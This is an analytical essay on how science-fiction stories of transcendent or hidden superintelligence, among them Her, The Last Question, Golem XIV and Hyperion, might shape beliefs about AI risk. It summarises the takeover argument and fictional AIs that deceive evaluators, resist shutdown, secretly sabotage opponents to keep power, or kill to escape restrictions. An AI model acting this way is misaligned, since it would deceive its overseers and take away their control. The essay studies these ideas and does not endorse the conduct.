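# Science-fiction depictions of transcendent superintelligence and their effect on beliefs about AI risk

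## What transcendent superintelligence means and how a story could change beliefs

At the end of Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), Samantha, an artificially intelligent operating system, tells the lonely letter-writer who has fallen in love with her that she and the other systems are leaving. She says she cannot explain where they are going because he would not understand. The systems have already found a way to run without matter. After they leave, two of the humans sit on a roof and watch the sun come up.

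Samantha undergoes transcendence, in which a machine mind passes beyond matter, ordinary space, human sight or human understanding. Science fiction has many versions of it. It is harder to establish whether they have changed anyone's beliefs about real AI, partly because researchers who study fiction and AI have mostly studied science fiction in general, or killer robots. Their findings may not apply to stories about transcendence.

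### Superintelligence, the singularity and AI risk

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly every area, from social skills and wisdom to creative work in science. This definition is still in common use. A chess program doesn't qualify because it does only one thing. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no single person can, but they don't qualify either because they aren't intellects. Bostrom points out that nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. A superintelligence in this sense would not have to go anywhere, and could run in an ordinary data center answering email.

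The idea of the singularity is more closely tied to science fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, built on an argument that the statistician I. J. Good had made in the 1960s. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, since that is intellectual work too. Its successors would be better designers still, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now discuss much the same loop as recursive self-improvement, which BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes as AI systems designing, training and deploying more capable successors. Vinge added that at some point human models of the world would stop working and people would be unable to predict what came next. He expected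 this to happen between 2005 and 2030, and he thought that writers of technically careful science fiction had noticed the problem first, because they "felt an opaque wall across the future" whenever they tried to set a story beyond that point.

That wall is a limit on forecasting. The weather two months from now is also unpredictable, but people will be able to see it when it comes. Similarly, even if humans cannot predict what a superintelligence will do, it doesn't follow that they will be unable to see it or that it will be gone. Vinge comes closer to Samantha's excuse when he imagines running a dog's mind at enormous speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to one human insight. If the gap between people and a superintelligence were of that kind, "you would not understand" might be true. But Vinge did not find this comforting. He listed the physical extinction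 of humanity among the possible outcomes and added that it might not be the scariest.

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes severe harm, up to human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. The argument for taking it seriously is that an AI system, even without malice, may pursue goals its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems by rewarding outputs that score well, rather than writing out their goals line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

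This kind of error is harmless in a game but dangerous in a system that can plan better than its overseers. Whatever its goal, such a system has a reason to prevent people from switching it off or retraining it, since it could not reach that goal afterwards. It also has a reason to gather computers, money and energy, which help with almost any goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell to this effect and describes a school of thought that considers the mistake irreversible once the system is running.

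One can reject this argument at several points. It assumes that great intelligence does not bring good morals, but *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a tradition going back to Kant held the opposite. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, other critics expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of the standard method for training AI on human feedback, is more worried. In lectures printed in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He puts the odds at about 50% if developers build as fast and as easily as they can, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion. By a takeover he means that AI systems are in charge on Earth, and that a person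 would have about as much success stopping them as stopping the US military.

In the scenario that alarms researchers, a machine remains in the world and competes for control of it. Christiano and Russell both describe machines that stay, and Russell's try to acquire computers and power stations. The ending of *Her*, in which the AIs leave, is therefore an odd comparison.

### Leaving, hiding and rebelling

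There are two main kinds of transcendence story. In a departure story, the machine mind goes away and leaves humans behind. In a hidden-machine story, it stays in the world, but people cannot observe it or cannot understand it. A single work can be both, as in the film *Her*, where the AI Samantha talks to thousands of other people at once without her lover's knowledge before she leaves.

The famous story about AI, in which machines turn on humans, belongs to neither family. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", manufactured workers rebel and destroy their masters. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 review by Britain's Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, follows that plot down to the *Terminator* films. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) finds that most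 shows about AI going wrong have a massive AI that becomes self-aware and tries to destroy humanity. In one variant, *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the computer imprisons people to end war. The same paper counts *Her* among the least apocalyptic failures because the systems' unforeseen love affairs leave most of the humans better off. It does not discuss the systems' departure at the end of the film.

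Viewers who took these stories as guides to the future would form different beliefs from each kind. From an uprising story, they would learn that the machines will be visible and hostile, and that somebody will have to fight them. From a departure story, they might learn that very capable machines lose interest in people, so the problem solves itself, or perhaps that people will grow dependent on something that then abandons them. A hidden-machine story suggests that no inspection could settle whether the machine is dangerous, which could make viewers more afraid or just resigned. These effects are guesses, but they show why a study of *The Terminator* cannot stand in for a study of *Her*, since the two films might push opinion in opposite directions.

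A machine can also lack a body without being hidden, though the two are easy to confuse. The Royal Society review describes a notable sub-genre of bodiless AI, including the mainframe in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and the benevolent Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Heinlein's mainframe has no face, but the characters know where it is and can talk to it. Counting every bodiless AI as transcendent would give far too high a number.

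### How a story might reach a belief

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasons people give for their opinions about AI risk, describes two speakers who argue that a century of robot-takeover fiction has taught the public to see a takeover as the logical next step. They think public fear comes from cultural conditioning and has little to do with the actual danger. This causal claim needs an explanation of how a film changes what a person expects of the future, and researchers have proposed several.

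The simplest way a story could change beliefs is through recall. People tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes quickly to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Nobody has met a superintelligence, so the examples have to come from elsewhere. When Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students in Budapest, the first image that came to mind for many of them was from *Terminator*. This shows that the film is easy to recall, but not that ease of recall made anyone think such a future more likely. If recall is the route that matters, stories of transcendence are at a disadvantage, because a departing operating system is less striking than an armed robot.

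A story can also supply a narrative template, a familiar plot that people use to imagine or explain the future. When asked for a distant negative future, one of the Budapest students answered "Like the Matrix!" and trusted the interviewer to know the rest. Templates work even on people who do not believe the story, because they provide an order of events. In *Her*, the machines become useful, then become strange, and then leave. Someone who has seen the film once has a ready answer to what happens after AI overtakes human intelligence and does not have to work one out. This looks like the most promising way for stories about transcendence to change beliefs, if only because it does not depend on seeing the same ending many times.

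Transportation is the state of being absorbed in a story. Objecting to a claim takes attention, and an absorbed reader's attention is on the characters, so claims in the background of the plot may go unchallenged. Viewers of *Her* who are grieving with Samantha's lover are probably not asking how software could run without hardware. On this account, the strength of the effect depends on how absorbed a person is, so two people could watch the same film and come away with different beliefs.

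Cultivation is slower. The theory, first developed for television, holds that long exposure to a medium moves people's beliefs towards what that medium usually shows. Later researchers applied it to single genres, including science fiction. Cultivation needs a repeated pattern, which can differ from place to place. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts hyper-aggressive Western machines like the Terminator with those in Japanese fiction, which are more often friends or tools, like the robot cat Doraemon. If science fiction rarely shows machines departing, a lifetime of it should do little to make people expect a departure. It might still teach them something common to stories of departure and uprising, such as that machines outgrow their makers quickly and all at once.

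The routes can reinforce one another. People who become absorbed in science fiction have a reason to watch more of it, which increases the exposure that drives cultivation. This also makes the routes hard for an observer to tell apart. Partly for this reason, Brewer and Cuddy drew on both transportation and cultivation in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, a survey of 1,015 Americans published in 2025.

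### Imagining a future and expecting it

"Belief" has covered several different things so far, and a story may change one without changing the others. Vicsek and Pinter separate imagination, meaning what a person can picture, from expectation, meaning what the person thinks likely. In their interviews, students first described good and bad futures regardless of the odds, and in another part said what they thought would really happen. "Belief" can also mean an attitude, which is a feeling for or against AI, such as fear or enthusiasm, or a policy preference, which is what someone wants governments or companies to do about AI.

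Someone could consistently picture Samantha's departure in detail, give it no chance of happening, feel warmly about AI because of the film, and still want strict licensing of AI companies. Studies have found similar differences between related attitudes. In Brewer and Cuddy's survey, watching science fiction was more clearly associated with support for mind uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, than with belief that it will happen. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about AI as an existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Neither result is about transcendence, and the narratives in the second study were not fiction, but the results do mean that researchers can't treat a measure of fear as a measure of expectation.

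Vicsek and Pinter's students seldom treated a film as a forecast, but many thought that a milder version of its problem could be real. An uprising has obvious milder versions, such as a system that resists correction, but departure stories, in which an AI leaves the physical universe, do not. A mild case might be a companion app that shuts down overnight, or an AI whose reasoning its own developers can no longer follow. If viewers translate the ending of *Her* into something like that, a questionnaire about whether AI will "transcend" would miss the effect.

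### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A count of films or novels shows only what was available to audiences. Surveys that ask people both what they watch and what they think provide better evidence of influence, but a link between the two has several possible explanations. Watching science fiction may make people keener on mind uploading, people who are already keen on such things may choose to watch science fiction, or a third trait, such as a love of gadgets, may produce both. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart by surveying each person once, however many people they survey, and statistical controls remove only the third traits that were measured.

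Experiments can show whether a story changes beliefs. If researchers randomly assign people to watch different clips, any difference in their answers afterwards comes from the clips or from chance. Because the clips are short and people usually answer soon after watching, these experiments are a reasonable test of transportation but a poor test of cultivation, which is supposed to take years.

Interviews are good for showing how a person uses a film while thinking aloud, but they cannot show what that person would have thought if the film had never existed. Letters, speeches and memoirs have a similar weakness as evidence about researchers or officials. An executive who names *Her* as an inspiration may already have had the product in mind and picked the film because everyone would know it. A record is more persuasive when it dates from before the decision and the story explains some feature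 of that decision better than anything else does.

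## Stories in which the machine mind leaves

Writers had been sending superior minds out of the universe for more than half a century before Samantha left. The ending is common enough that TV Tropes, a wiki where fans catalog recurring plot devices, has a heading for it, "Ascend to a Higher Plane of Existence". Stories that fit the heading differ widely in where the mind goes, how it gets there, why it goes, and what happens to the people who stay. In some the mind vanishes for good, in others it continues to answer questions, and in one a transformed human comes back as master of the Earth.

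### Multivac, the monolith builders and Golem

In Asimov's *The Last Question* (1956), the machine leaves ordinary space so gradually that hardly anyone remarks on it. The story opens in 2061 with Multivac, a computer miles long that adjusts and corrects itself because no human could do it fast enough. Two drunk technicians bet five dollars on whether anyone can reverse entropy, the running-down of the universe. Multivac prints that it has insufficient data for a meaningful answer. Asimov repeats the scene over ten trillion years, with new people and a later computer each time. The Galactic AC is a thousand feet across. Its successor, the Universal AC, looks like a two-foot globe, but most of it lies in hyperspace, the region outside ordinary space that starships travel through. The Cosmic AC is entirely outside ordinary space and is made of something that is neither matter nor energy.

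Each computer designs the next, which is roughly the loop that Good would describe in the 1960s as an intelligence explosion, although each step takes Asimov's machines a million years or more. Asimov doesn't explain how a computer could run on neither matter nor energy, and one character says he cannot imagine what form the machine takes in hyperspace. Asimov also gives no motive for the move out of space, which simply happens as the computers improve.

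Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" is only partly a departure story, because the machine leaves the universe but the people go with it. It keeps answering questions from hyperspace, while automatons look after the bodies that people's minds have left behind. Human minds eventually fuse with it one by one, which Asimov describes as a gain. Alone after the end of space and time, it works out how to reverse entropy and says "LET THERE BE LIGHT!" Over the story's ten trillion years, no character asks whether the machine deserves their trust. Anyone who took the story as a forecast would expect a superintelligence to stay helpful however far it gets beyond human understanding.

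Open Culture's *Isaac Asimov's Favorite Story "The Last Question" Read by Leonard Nimoy* (2015) quotes Asimov on why he liked the story best. The idea came to him all at once, and he hardly had to change a word. He also mentioned its strange effect on readers, who often wrote to ask for the title of a story they thought might be his. They remembered the plot but not the title, and the story was always "The Last Question". This is some evidence that a departure plot can work as a narrative template that readers remember after forgetting the title. The evidence is weak because readers who had also forgotten the plot would not have written, and the letters show only that readers remembered the ending, not that they expected it to happen.

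In Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the minds that escape matter belong to the aliens who built the black monoliths. The novel's best-known AI, the ship's computer HAL 9000, does not transcend. It kills most of the crew, and the astronaut David Bowman disconnects it. The aliens began as flesh and blood, then moved their brains, and later only their thoughts, into machines. They became living spaceships, but this machine stage soon ended. They learned to store knowledge in the structure of space itself and turned into pure energy, which Clarke presents as a liberation from "the tyranny of matter".

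The aliens in Clarke's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) cultivated intelligence across the galaxy, sometimes weeding it out, and they still watch over their experiments after becoming pure energy. They remake Bowman as the Star-Child, who returns to Earth, sets off an orbiting nuclear weapon by willing it, and wonders what to do next now that he is master of a world whose people have no say. The prologue of Clarke's *3001: The Final Odyssey* (1997) retells the aliens' ascent and adds that the instruments they left behind no longer always obeyed, and sometimes "discovered and sought goals of their own". Clarke's universe therefore still has a control problem with the machines that remain after the highest minds have gone beyond matter.

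In an epilogue written in 1982, Clarke explained that he had stopped where he did because the book was about the next stage of human evolution. Asking him to depict that stage, he said, was as absurd as asking the man-ape of the opening chapters to describe Bowman's world. Vinge later said that science-fiction writers had run into this wall. Readers kept writing to ask what happened next, though, and Clarke eventually wrote a sequel. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *2001*, the last part of Stanley Kubrick's film mostly baffled audiences, and its final moments make no sense without Clarke's text, which was not yet in the shops when the film opened. The history of the aliens therefore probably did not shape what those first audiences came to believe about the future of intelligence.

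Stanisław Lem's Golem is the only one of these minds that lectures on its own situation. Bereś (2015) sets out its fictional history in *Potwór z Massachusetts*. The Pentagon orders the machine as an "Ultimate Strategist" to command American forces in a total war, and its builders finish it under the Rocky Mountains around 2025. But Golem has no interest in war and ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it talks to scholars about the place of humans in evolution and about itself. *Golem XIV* consists of two of these lectures, with an invented foreword and an afterword dated 2047. Golem uses graphs to show how far its intellect exceeds Einstein's and Newton's, then says that an earlier military computer, Honest Annie, has gone much further than it has.

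Golem then stops talking. The *Golem XIV* page on Lem's official website, Lem.pl, calls this an "inexplicable departure from the human world", although the hardware is still there. In the second lecture, Golem describes the growth of intelligence as a climb through levels separated by zones of silence. A mind that crosses one of these zones can no longer talk to those below. The people at MIT can't tell whether Golem has crossed over, failed in the attempt or lost interest in them. This makes the book similar to hidden-machine stories, because a departure and a refusal to speak would look the same from outside.

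In *Lem's Opinion*, Lem says he agreed with much of what Golem says about humans being an accident of evolution, though Golem puts it with more pathos. He rejected its view that human emotions and the principles of the Gospels are redundant. Writing the lectures also persuaded him that a brain can exist without a personality, which is why Golem says that simulating a character would constrain its mind. Because Lem designed Golem without a temperament, it makes little sense to ask whether it left out of boredom or contempt, as one might ask about Samantha.

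### Banks and the Sublime

In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, old civilizations usually end by "Subliming", when most of the population passes together into the Sublime, a realm in higher dimensions folded up inside the ordinary ones. *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012) covers the last few weeks before a people called the Gzilt do this. Banks explains the departure in more detail than Asimov or Lem, with extra dimensions and a fixed date, but he leaves the nature of the Sublime vague. The Gzilt go because everyone agrees that existence there is far richer. One of the Minds, the Culture's superintelligent machines, has been to the Sublime and come back. The other Minds question it but learn almost nothing useful, because it cannot put the experience into terms that apply outside, even for other superintelligences.

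As the Gzilt prepare to leave, a politician has people killed to keep the departure on schedule, while scavenger species compete for the planets and equipment the Gzilt will leave behind. The main character decides to stay.

An earlier novel, *Look to Windward* (2000), contains two ideas that bear more directly on AI. The first is that an AI built without any of its makers' cultural leanings Sublimes as soon as it can, as the Culture has learned. Leaving is therefore the default in Banks's universe, and the Minds that run human society stay because their builders gave them attachments. The second idea is less comforting. Part of a species called the Chelgrians has Sublimed but keeps in touch with the living, and the departed demand mass killing in revenge for a war before they will admit its dead to heaven. Some leaders of technology companies have read Banks, and what they took from him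 would depend a good deal on which of these novels they had in mind.

### Samantha's exit

*Her* is the only one of these works in which a departure breaks up a couple. *From Natural Selection to Digital Transcendence* (Sharma, 2026) quotes a scene from the middle of the film in which Samantha consoles herself for having no body by saying that she and her lover, Theodore, are both made of matter and so are under the same blanket. On a later picnic, she has changed her mind. BPSI's *An Off the Couch Discussion of the Film Her (2013)* quotes her telling Theodore and his friends that she loves having no body because she is not "tethered to time and space" inside something that will die. She then apologizes for her tactlessness. When she leaves, she also gives up matter, which she had said she and Theodore shared.

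In *Her*, Jonze reveals little about where Samantha goes. In the farewell that Branstetter quotes in *Is ‘Her’ about humanity, or how we’re transcending it?*, she calls it "a place not of the physical world", says it is hard to explain, and tells Theodore to come and find her if he ever gets there. The operating systems leave through an upgrade they arrange for themselves. They have also built a simulation of Alan Watts, a popularizer of Buddhism who died in 1973, and The New Atlantis describes him as their guru. Nobody in the film asks how software could run without hardware. In The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, the critic John Clute complains that the film leaves the escape from matter "totally unexamined", as science fiction usually does, and calls the device a "budget-driven deus ex machina".

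In *Her*, Samantha leaves Theodore because she has outgrown him. By then she is talking to 8,316 others at once and is in love with 641 of them. Kurzweil (2013), the inventor and forecaster of the singularity, was not convinced. He wrote that if the systems are growing so fast, each relationship takes up an ever smaller share of their capacity, so they could easily keep their human partners. He thought the ending was there to let Theodore pursue a "real girl". Kurzweil had a stake in the question, because he forecasts that people will merge with AI, and the film shows the two separating. But the film's numbers support his objection, since a system that can hold 8,316 conversations at once can also keep talking to Theodore.

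Jonze did not defend the ending as a prediction. WGBH's *Spike Jonze Opens His Heart for Her* (2013) reports that when an NPR interviewer asked about the film's larger themes, he called it an emotional film and said that intellectual questions were "only half the story". In another interview he described technology as the setting and intimacy as the subject. Grantland's *Spike Jonze Would Like You to Know 'Her' Is NOT About Technology* found it a little naïve of him to insist that the film had nothing to say about technology. Both can be right, since viewers can learn things from a film that its maker didn't intend. But Jonze's comments make it hard to treat the exit as his considered view of what AI would do.

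| Work | Where the mind goes | How | Why | The people who stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Last Question* | Hyperspace | Each computer designs a better one | Asimov gives no motive | Their minds eventually fuse with it |
| *2001* (novel) | Anywhere, as pure energy | The aliens move into machines, then into the structure of space | Freedom from matter | The aliens still watch them, and the Star-Child returns |
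| *Golem XIV* | Nobody knows | Golem climbs to a level that cannot speak to lower ones | To think further | They are left with its silence |
| *The Hydrogen Sonata* | The Sublime, in higher dimensions | Most of a society crosses at once | A richer existence | Scavengers compete for what remains |
| *Her* | Somewhere outside the physical world | The systems upgrade themselves | They have outgrown people | They grieve and turn to each other |

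### A character too powerful for the story

Kurzweil's complaint about Samantha's departure in *Her* is a good one about the film's logic, but the departure also lets the film avoid questions about control. Samantha has already sent Theodore's letters to a publisher without asking him, and she can read a book in an instant. If she stayed, Jonze would have to show who could switch her off and what she and the other systems would do if somebody tried. The company that sold her would presumably object to its product leaving, but nobody from the company appears, and *The New Atlantis* raises the possibility that it had an unusual business model. Once the systems are gone, the film can leave these questions unanswered and end on Theodore's loss and how much he has grown.

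Claire Evans's *A ‘Flowers for Algernon’ for the Digital Age* (Grantland, 2014) compares *Her* with Daniel Keyes's novel *Flowers for Algernon*. In the novel, an operation makes a mentally disabled man brilliant, and he and his teacher can love each other only while their minds are roughly equal. When his intelligence fades, he reaches her level again. Samantha's intelligence only grows, and Evans writes that she slips out of Theodore's life before she becomes too omniscient and too scary. The story becomes one about the sadness of a couple growing apart instead of one about what such a being might do to people.

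The other authors treat their powerful characters differently, and not all of them settle how that power will be used. Asimov's computer becomes able to create a universe only when there is nobody left to rule. Banks uses the Sublime to explain why the oldest and strongest civilizations do not run the galaxy, which leaves room for adventures among the younger ones. Clarke does the reverse of Jonze by bringing the powerful mind home in his last pages, and he ends the story without revealing what it intends.

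Some critics applied the ending of *Her* to real AI. Evans hoped that future Samanthas would also leave before people began to worship them. Washington Free Beacon's *'Her' Review* compared the film with two nonfiction books, one promising a glorious future with AI and the other predicting humanity's demise, and interpreted Jonze as suggesting a third outcome in which nothing changes and AI "is just going to leave us". Sharma went furthest, concluding that the film, although fiction, presents a logical possibility, and that information may not need a physical structure in the future. Nothing in the film supports the claim about physical structure, because Jonze never shows what replaces the hardware. One would expect critics to hold these beliefs if departure stories influenced people, but three critics, who look for messages as part of their work, provide little evidence about other viewers.

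### Rival readings of *Her*

Viewers might also disagree about what happens in the last scenes. Clute thinks Theodore, Amy and their friends end the film better off, but he finds this troubling because the systems have tidied people up, made them more content and taught them to live with machinery they will never comprehend. He calls *Her* "a film about grooming" that resigns its audience to not owning the future. He also thinks the AIs will go on monitoring people, perhaps invisibly, which would make this a hidden-machine story. The film gives plenty of support for the claim that the systems improve people's lives, since Samantha does coax Theodore into a fuller life. Clute bases the claim about monitoring on the fact that nothing in the film contradicts it.

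In *Samantha Leaves*, a student project on portrayals of the posthuman, Malcolm (2019) reads Samantha's departure as a return to human control. Theodore buys Samantha, she does his secretarial work and laughs at his jokes, and when she wants something that does not suit him, she disappears. He keeps what he learned from her and writes to his ex-wife. Malcolm's argument is about the audience, so it holds even though Samantha chooses to go and Theodore is heartbroken. Viewers still see the film end in a world where no machine outranks a person any more.

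In *The singularity paradox*, Coyne says he chooses to read the film as the story of a takeover. In his reading, the systems lure lonely people into an "empathy trap" to learn from human feeling, and meld into a super mind that eventually takes over the universe. No scene shows a takeover, and one could read almost any benevolent character who leaves early the same way. The film does give his reading some support, because Samantha keeps thousands of relationships from Theodore until he asks, and a viewer might reasonably wonder what else she hasn't told him.

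Scholars disagree about whether the humans leave too. Sharma discusses a 2024 article by S. Roy, who sees humans and machines moving towards a "cosmic superorganism". Sharma replies that a superior AI would have no obligation to share authority with people, just as people have not shared it with other species. Sharma adds that in the film the AI abandons people, while most singularity stories imagine a partnership.

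*Her* can leave a viewer resigned, reassured or suspicious, depending on how they interpret the ending. A viewer who accepts Coyne's reading has in effect watched a film about AI risk. Clute, Malcolm and Coyne based their readings on the film itself and did not ask audiences how they understood it. A researcher studying whether *Her* makes people more or less worried about AI would first have to find out how those people interpreted the ending.

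### The older pattern of ascension

Several of these stories draw openly on religion. Asimov gives his computer God's first words in Genesis. In *2001*, Clarke describes biologists who, drawing on many religions, speculate that mind will one day free itself from matter and become what people used to call spirit. He adds that only God could lie beyond that. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Clarke, Arthur C* traces this mixture of religion and evolutionary transcendence to "The Sentinel", the short story from which *2001* grew.

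Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that the same mixture runs through popular science books about robots and AI. He compared them with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which divide the world into good and evil, express alienation from the present world, and promise a new one where the saved will live in purified bodies. Geraci found counterparts to all of this in writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, with the biological body in place of the fallen world and the upload as the purified body. According to Coyne's summary, Moravec held that a person is a pattern of information and "the rest is mere jelly". He imagined computers resurrecting the long dead, and a supercivilization spreading out from the sun until the whole universe is a single thinking entity.

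The comparison with apocalypse fits Asimov and Clarke well, but it fits *Her* and *Golem XIV* less well. In an apocalypse the faithful enter the new world, but Samantha leaves her believers behind on the roof. Stories in which a holy figure leaves are a closer match. In the Book of Acts, Jesus rises out of sight while his followers stand looking at the sky, and in the Second Book of Kings the prophet Elijah goes up in a whirlwind and leaves his cloak to his successor. Evans ends her review with a similar image of people on rooftops looking up at intelligences they once thought were theirs.

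One objection to Geraci's reading is that a resemblance shows neither where an idea came from nor whether it is false. Hope for a better life somewhere else is so common that a loose enough version of the pattern would also cover emigration. Forecasts of superintelligence also come with arguments, about computing power or about machines designing better machines, and whether those arguments are sound doesn't depend on what the forecasts resemble. A forecast's resemblance to the Book of Revelation is still a reason to ask why people like it, and perhaps to check it more carefully.

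Banks was an outspoken atheist, which makes it harder to infer belief from the pattern. In *The Hydrogen Sonata*, he gave the Gzilt a holy book that had proved uncannily accurate about science, which is part of why they think themselves special. Another species turns out to have written the book as an experiment, but the Gzilt still leave for their heaven on schedule.

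## Stories in which the machine mind stays but cannot be seen or understood

People in a hidden-machine story can't be sure whether the mind has gone, whereas the scavengers who move in after the Gzilt leave for the Sublime know that the owners have. The mind is still somewhere in the characters' world, and it may be listening to them, running their economy or ignoring them. Some authors hide it by spreading it through a network, so that it has no location. Others let it govern unnoticed, or give it thoughts that humans can't understand.

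### Minds spread through a network

At the start of William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), a rich family keeps two AIs, Wintermute in Berne and Neuromancer in Rio, which it built as halves of a single mind. The law forbids an AI as powerful as the two would be together, and a police body called the Turing Registry enforces the limits. One character says that every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead. But the family gave Wintermute a drive to merge with its other half, so it secretly assembles a crew of criminals, including a hacker named Case, to break the locks that prevent the merger. When Turing agents arrest Case, Wintermute kills them.

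The merger works, and the new mind spans the matrix, the worldwide network that Gibson's hackers move through as if it were a place, so people can no longer attack it at a single point. The mind contacts Case and says it has found another of its own kind in old recordings of signals from Alpha Centauri. Case asks whether it is running the world now, and it replies, "Things aren't different. Things are things." He has no way to check. He finds a new girlfriend and goes back to hacking, and Gibson ends the book without treating the outcome as either a rescue or a defeat.

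In Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995), the police spend much of their time chasing a hacker called the Puppet Master, but they catch only people whose minds it has taken over, such as a garbage collector. The Puppet Master turns out to be a program that a government agency wrote for political dirty work, and it became conscious while roaming the networks. It is less free than Gibson's AI, because it has to download itself into a manufactured body to escape the agency's network. Once it has a body, it asks for political asylum. It also wants to reproduce and eventually die, because it believes that living things do both, so it proposes merging with Major Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer who is mostly machine herself.

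She agrees. The resulting being wakes in a child-sized body and tells Kusanagi's partner that it is neither of the two it came from. It then looks out over the city and wonders where to go next in a net it calls vast and infinite. Oshii treats this as a birth. The danger in the film comes mainly from officials trying to destroy the evidence of what they made, and nobody asks whether the new being will be dangerous too. The being still has a body when the film ends, so living without a location is only a possibility.

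The last two *Mission: Impossible* films (2023 and 2025), directed by Christopher McQuarrie, treat a hidden machine mind as an emergency. A rogue AI called the Entity infiltrates the world's intelligence agencies and can fake anything people receive digitally, so officials go back to typewriters and paper. In the second film, it takes over the nuclear weapons of one country after another. The heroes can still use whatever is not connected to a network, including a Cold War sonar station, a pair of biplanes and one man's memory of a set of coordinates.

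The films soon tie the Entity to physical places, because the plot needs locations for its hero to reach. Its source code is in a sunken Russian submarine, and it needs a bunker in South Africa to survive the war it is planning. Ethan Hunt's team traps it on a small drive, which a colleague hands to him in Trafalgar Square. The films thus begin as a story about a hidden machine and end much closer to a story about an uprising. This makes them a poor test of how depictions of transcendence affect beliefs about AI risk, even though the first film reportedly added to a US president's worries about AI.

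### Rulers nobody notices

In Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), everyone knows that four great computers, the Machines, manage the economies of the world's four regions, and most people follow their advice, but the Machines' policy is secret. In 2052, Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small faults that should not occur, such as a surplus of steel and a canal behind schedule. Several of the people harmed by these faults have ties to the Society for Humanity, a movement against the Machines. Byerley suspects its members of sabotaging the system by ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to suppress them.

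Susan Calvin, an expert on robot minds, tells him that such sabotage cannot work. If a manager ignores an instruction, the result becomes part of the data, and the Machine allows for it next time. So the faults must be deliberate. Asimov's robots obey a First Law that forbids them to harm a human being or let one come to harm, and Calvin thinks the Machines have extended it to humanity. They have concluded that humanity needs them, so they slightly damage the careers of people who might get rid of them. They keep this secret because knowing about it would make people angry.

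Byerley is horrified, but Calvin suggests that the Machines' control may be wonderful. She argues that war is over and that people never controlled their own future anyway, because economic and natural forces always did. Asimov gives her the last word, so the story seems to be about safety, but it also describes a complete loss of human control, in which even disobedience only gives the Machines more data. Nobody tests Calvin's explanation. She infers a benevolent plan from a handful of faults, but the same faults would fit a machine that protects its position for its own reasons. Readers can dismiss that possibility only because Asimov has told them about the First Law.

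Dan Simmons imagines a much worse secret ruler in the four novels that begin with *Hyperion* (1989). The TechnoCore is a civilization of AIs that presents itself as humanity's ally. It advises the Hegemony, a government of more than 200 planets, and built and runs the farcasters, portals that let people step from one world to another. Nobody knows where its hardware is. In *The Fall of Hyperion* (1990), the Hegemony's leader, Meina Gladstone, learns that the Core carried out an invasion she had blamed on a rival branch of humanity, and that it lives inside the farcaster network, where it has been using travelers' brains as processors.

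In Simmons's story, people can at least act once they know this, and Gladstone orders the destruction of every portal. Planets that had relied on the network collapse into riots, and she lets a mob kill her as partial penance. In the later novels, set almost three centuries afterward, the Core has survived, though most people believe it is gone. It secretly works with the Catholic Church, which now rules much of human space and can raise the dead with the Core's help. Humanity is again under a hidden government, after giving up its civilization to remove the first.

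Most of the time, citizens of Asimov's world and Simmons's would see much the same good advice, prosperity and occasional trouble that nobody can quite explain. Asimov's machines are looking after people and Simmons's are feeding on them, but the difference lies entirely in the machines' motives, which ordinary citizens cannot observe.

### Minds beyond human understanding

In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), how well a mind can work depends on where it is in the galaxy. Close to the center, hardly any thought is possible. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where human brains work but true AI does not. Farther out is the Beyond, with AI and faster-than-light travel, and past that is the Transcend. A civilization that reaches its singularity can become a superintelligence called a Power. Powers always move to the Transcend, where no one else understands what they do, but they can still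 affect the rest of the galaxy, unlike the machine minds in departure stories.

People in the Beyond study the Powers in a field called applied theology, and they can see what a Power does even when they cannot follow its thinking. Human researchers accidentally wake a Power called the Blight in an ancient archive. It takes over whole civilizations and spreads propaganda over the interstellar network. Another Power, Old One, rebuilds a dead spaceman named Pham Nuwen to act as its agent. While the Blight is killing it, Old One forces so much information into Pham's head that he nearly dies.

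Pham uses this information to set off the Countermeasure, a device that pushes the Slow Zone outward by thousands of light-years. This destroys the Blight, which cannot function there, along with thousands of civilizations that depended on the physics of the Beyond. Trillions die, and Pham dies as well. Humans play an essential part, but mostly as couriers for a weapon that far superior minds designed. In this novel, safety from superintelligence depends on location. People are safe in places where nothing can think that well, but there they must give up everything else that advanced machines could do for them.

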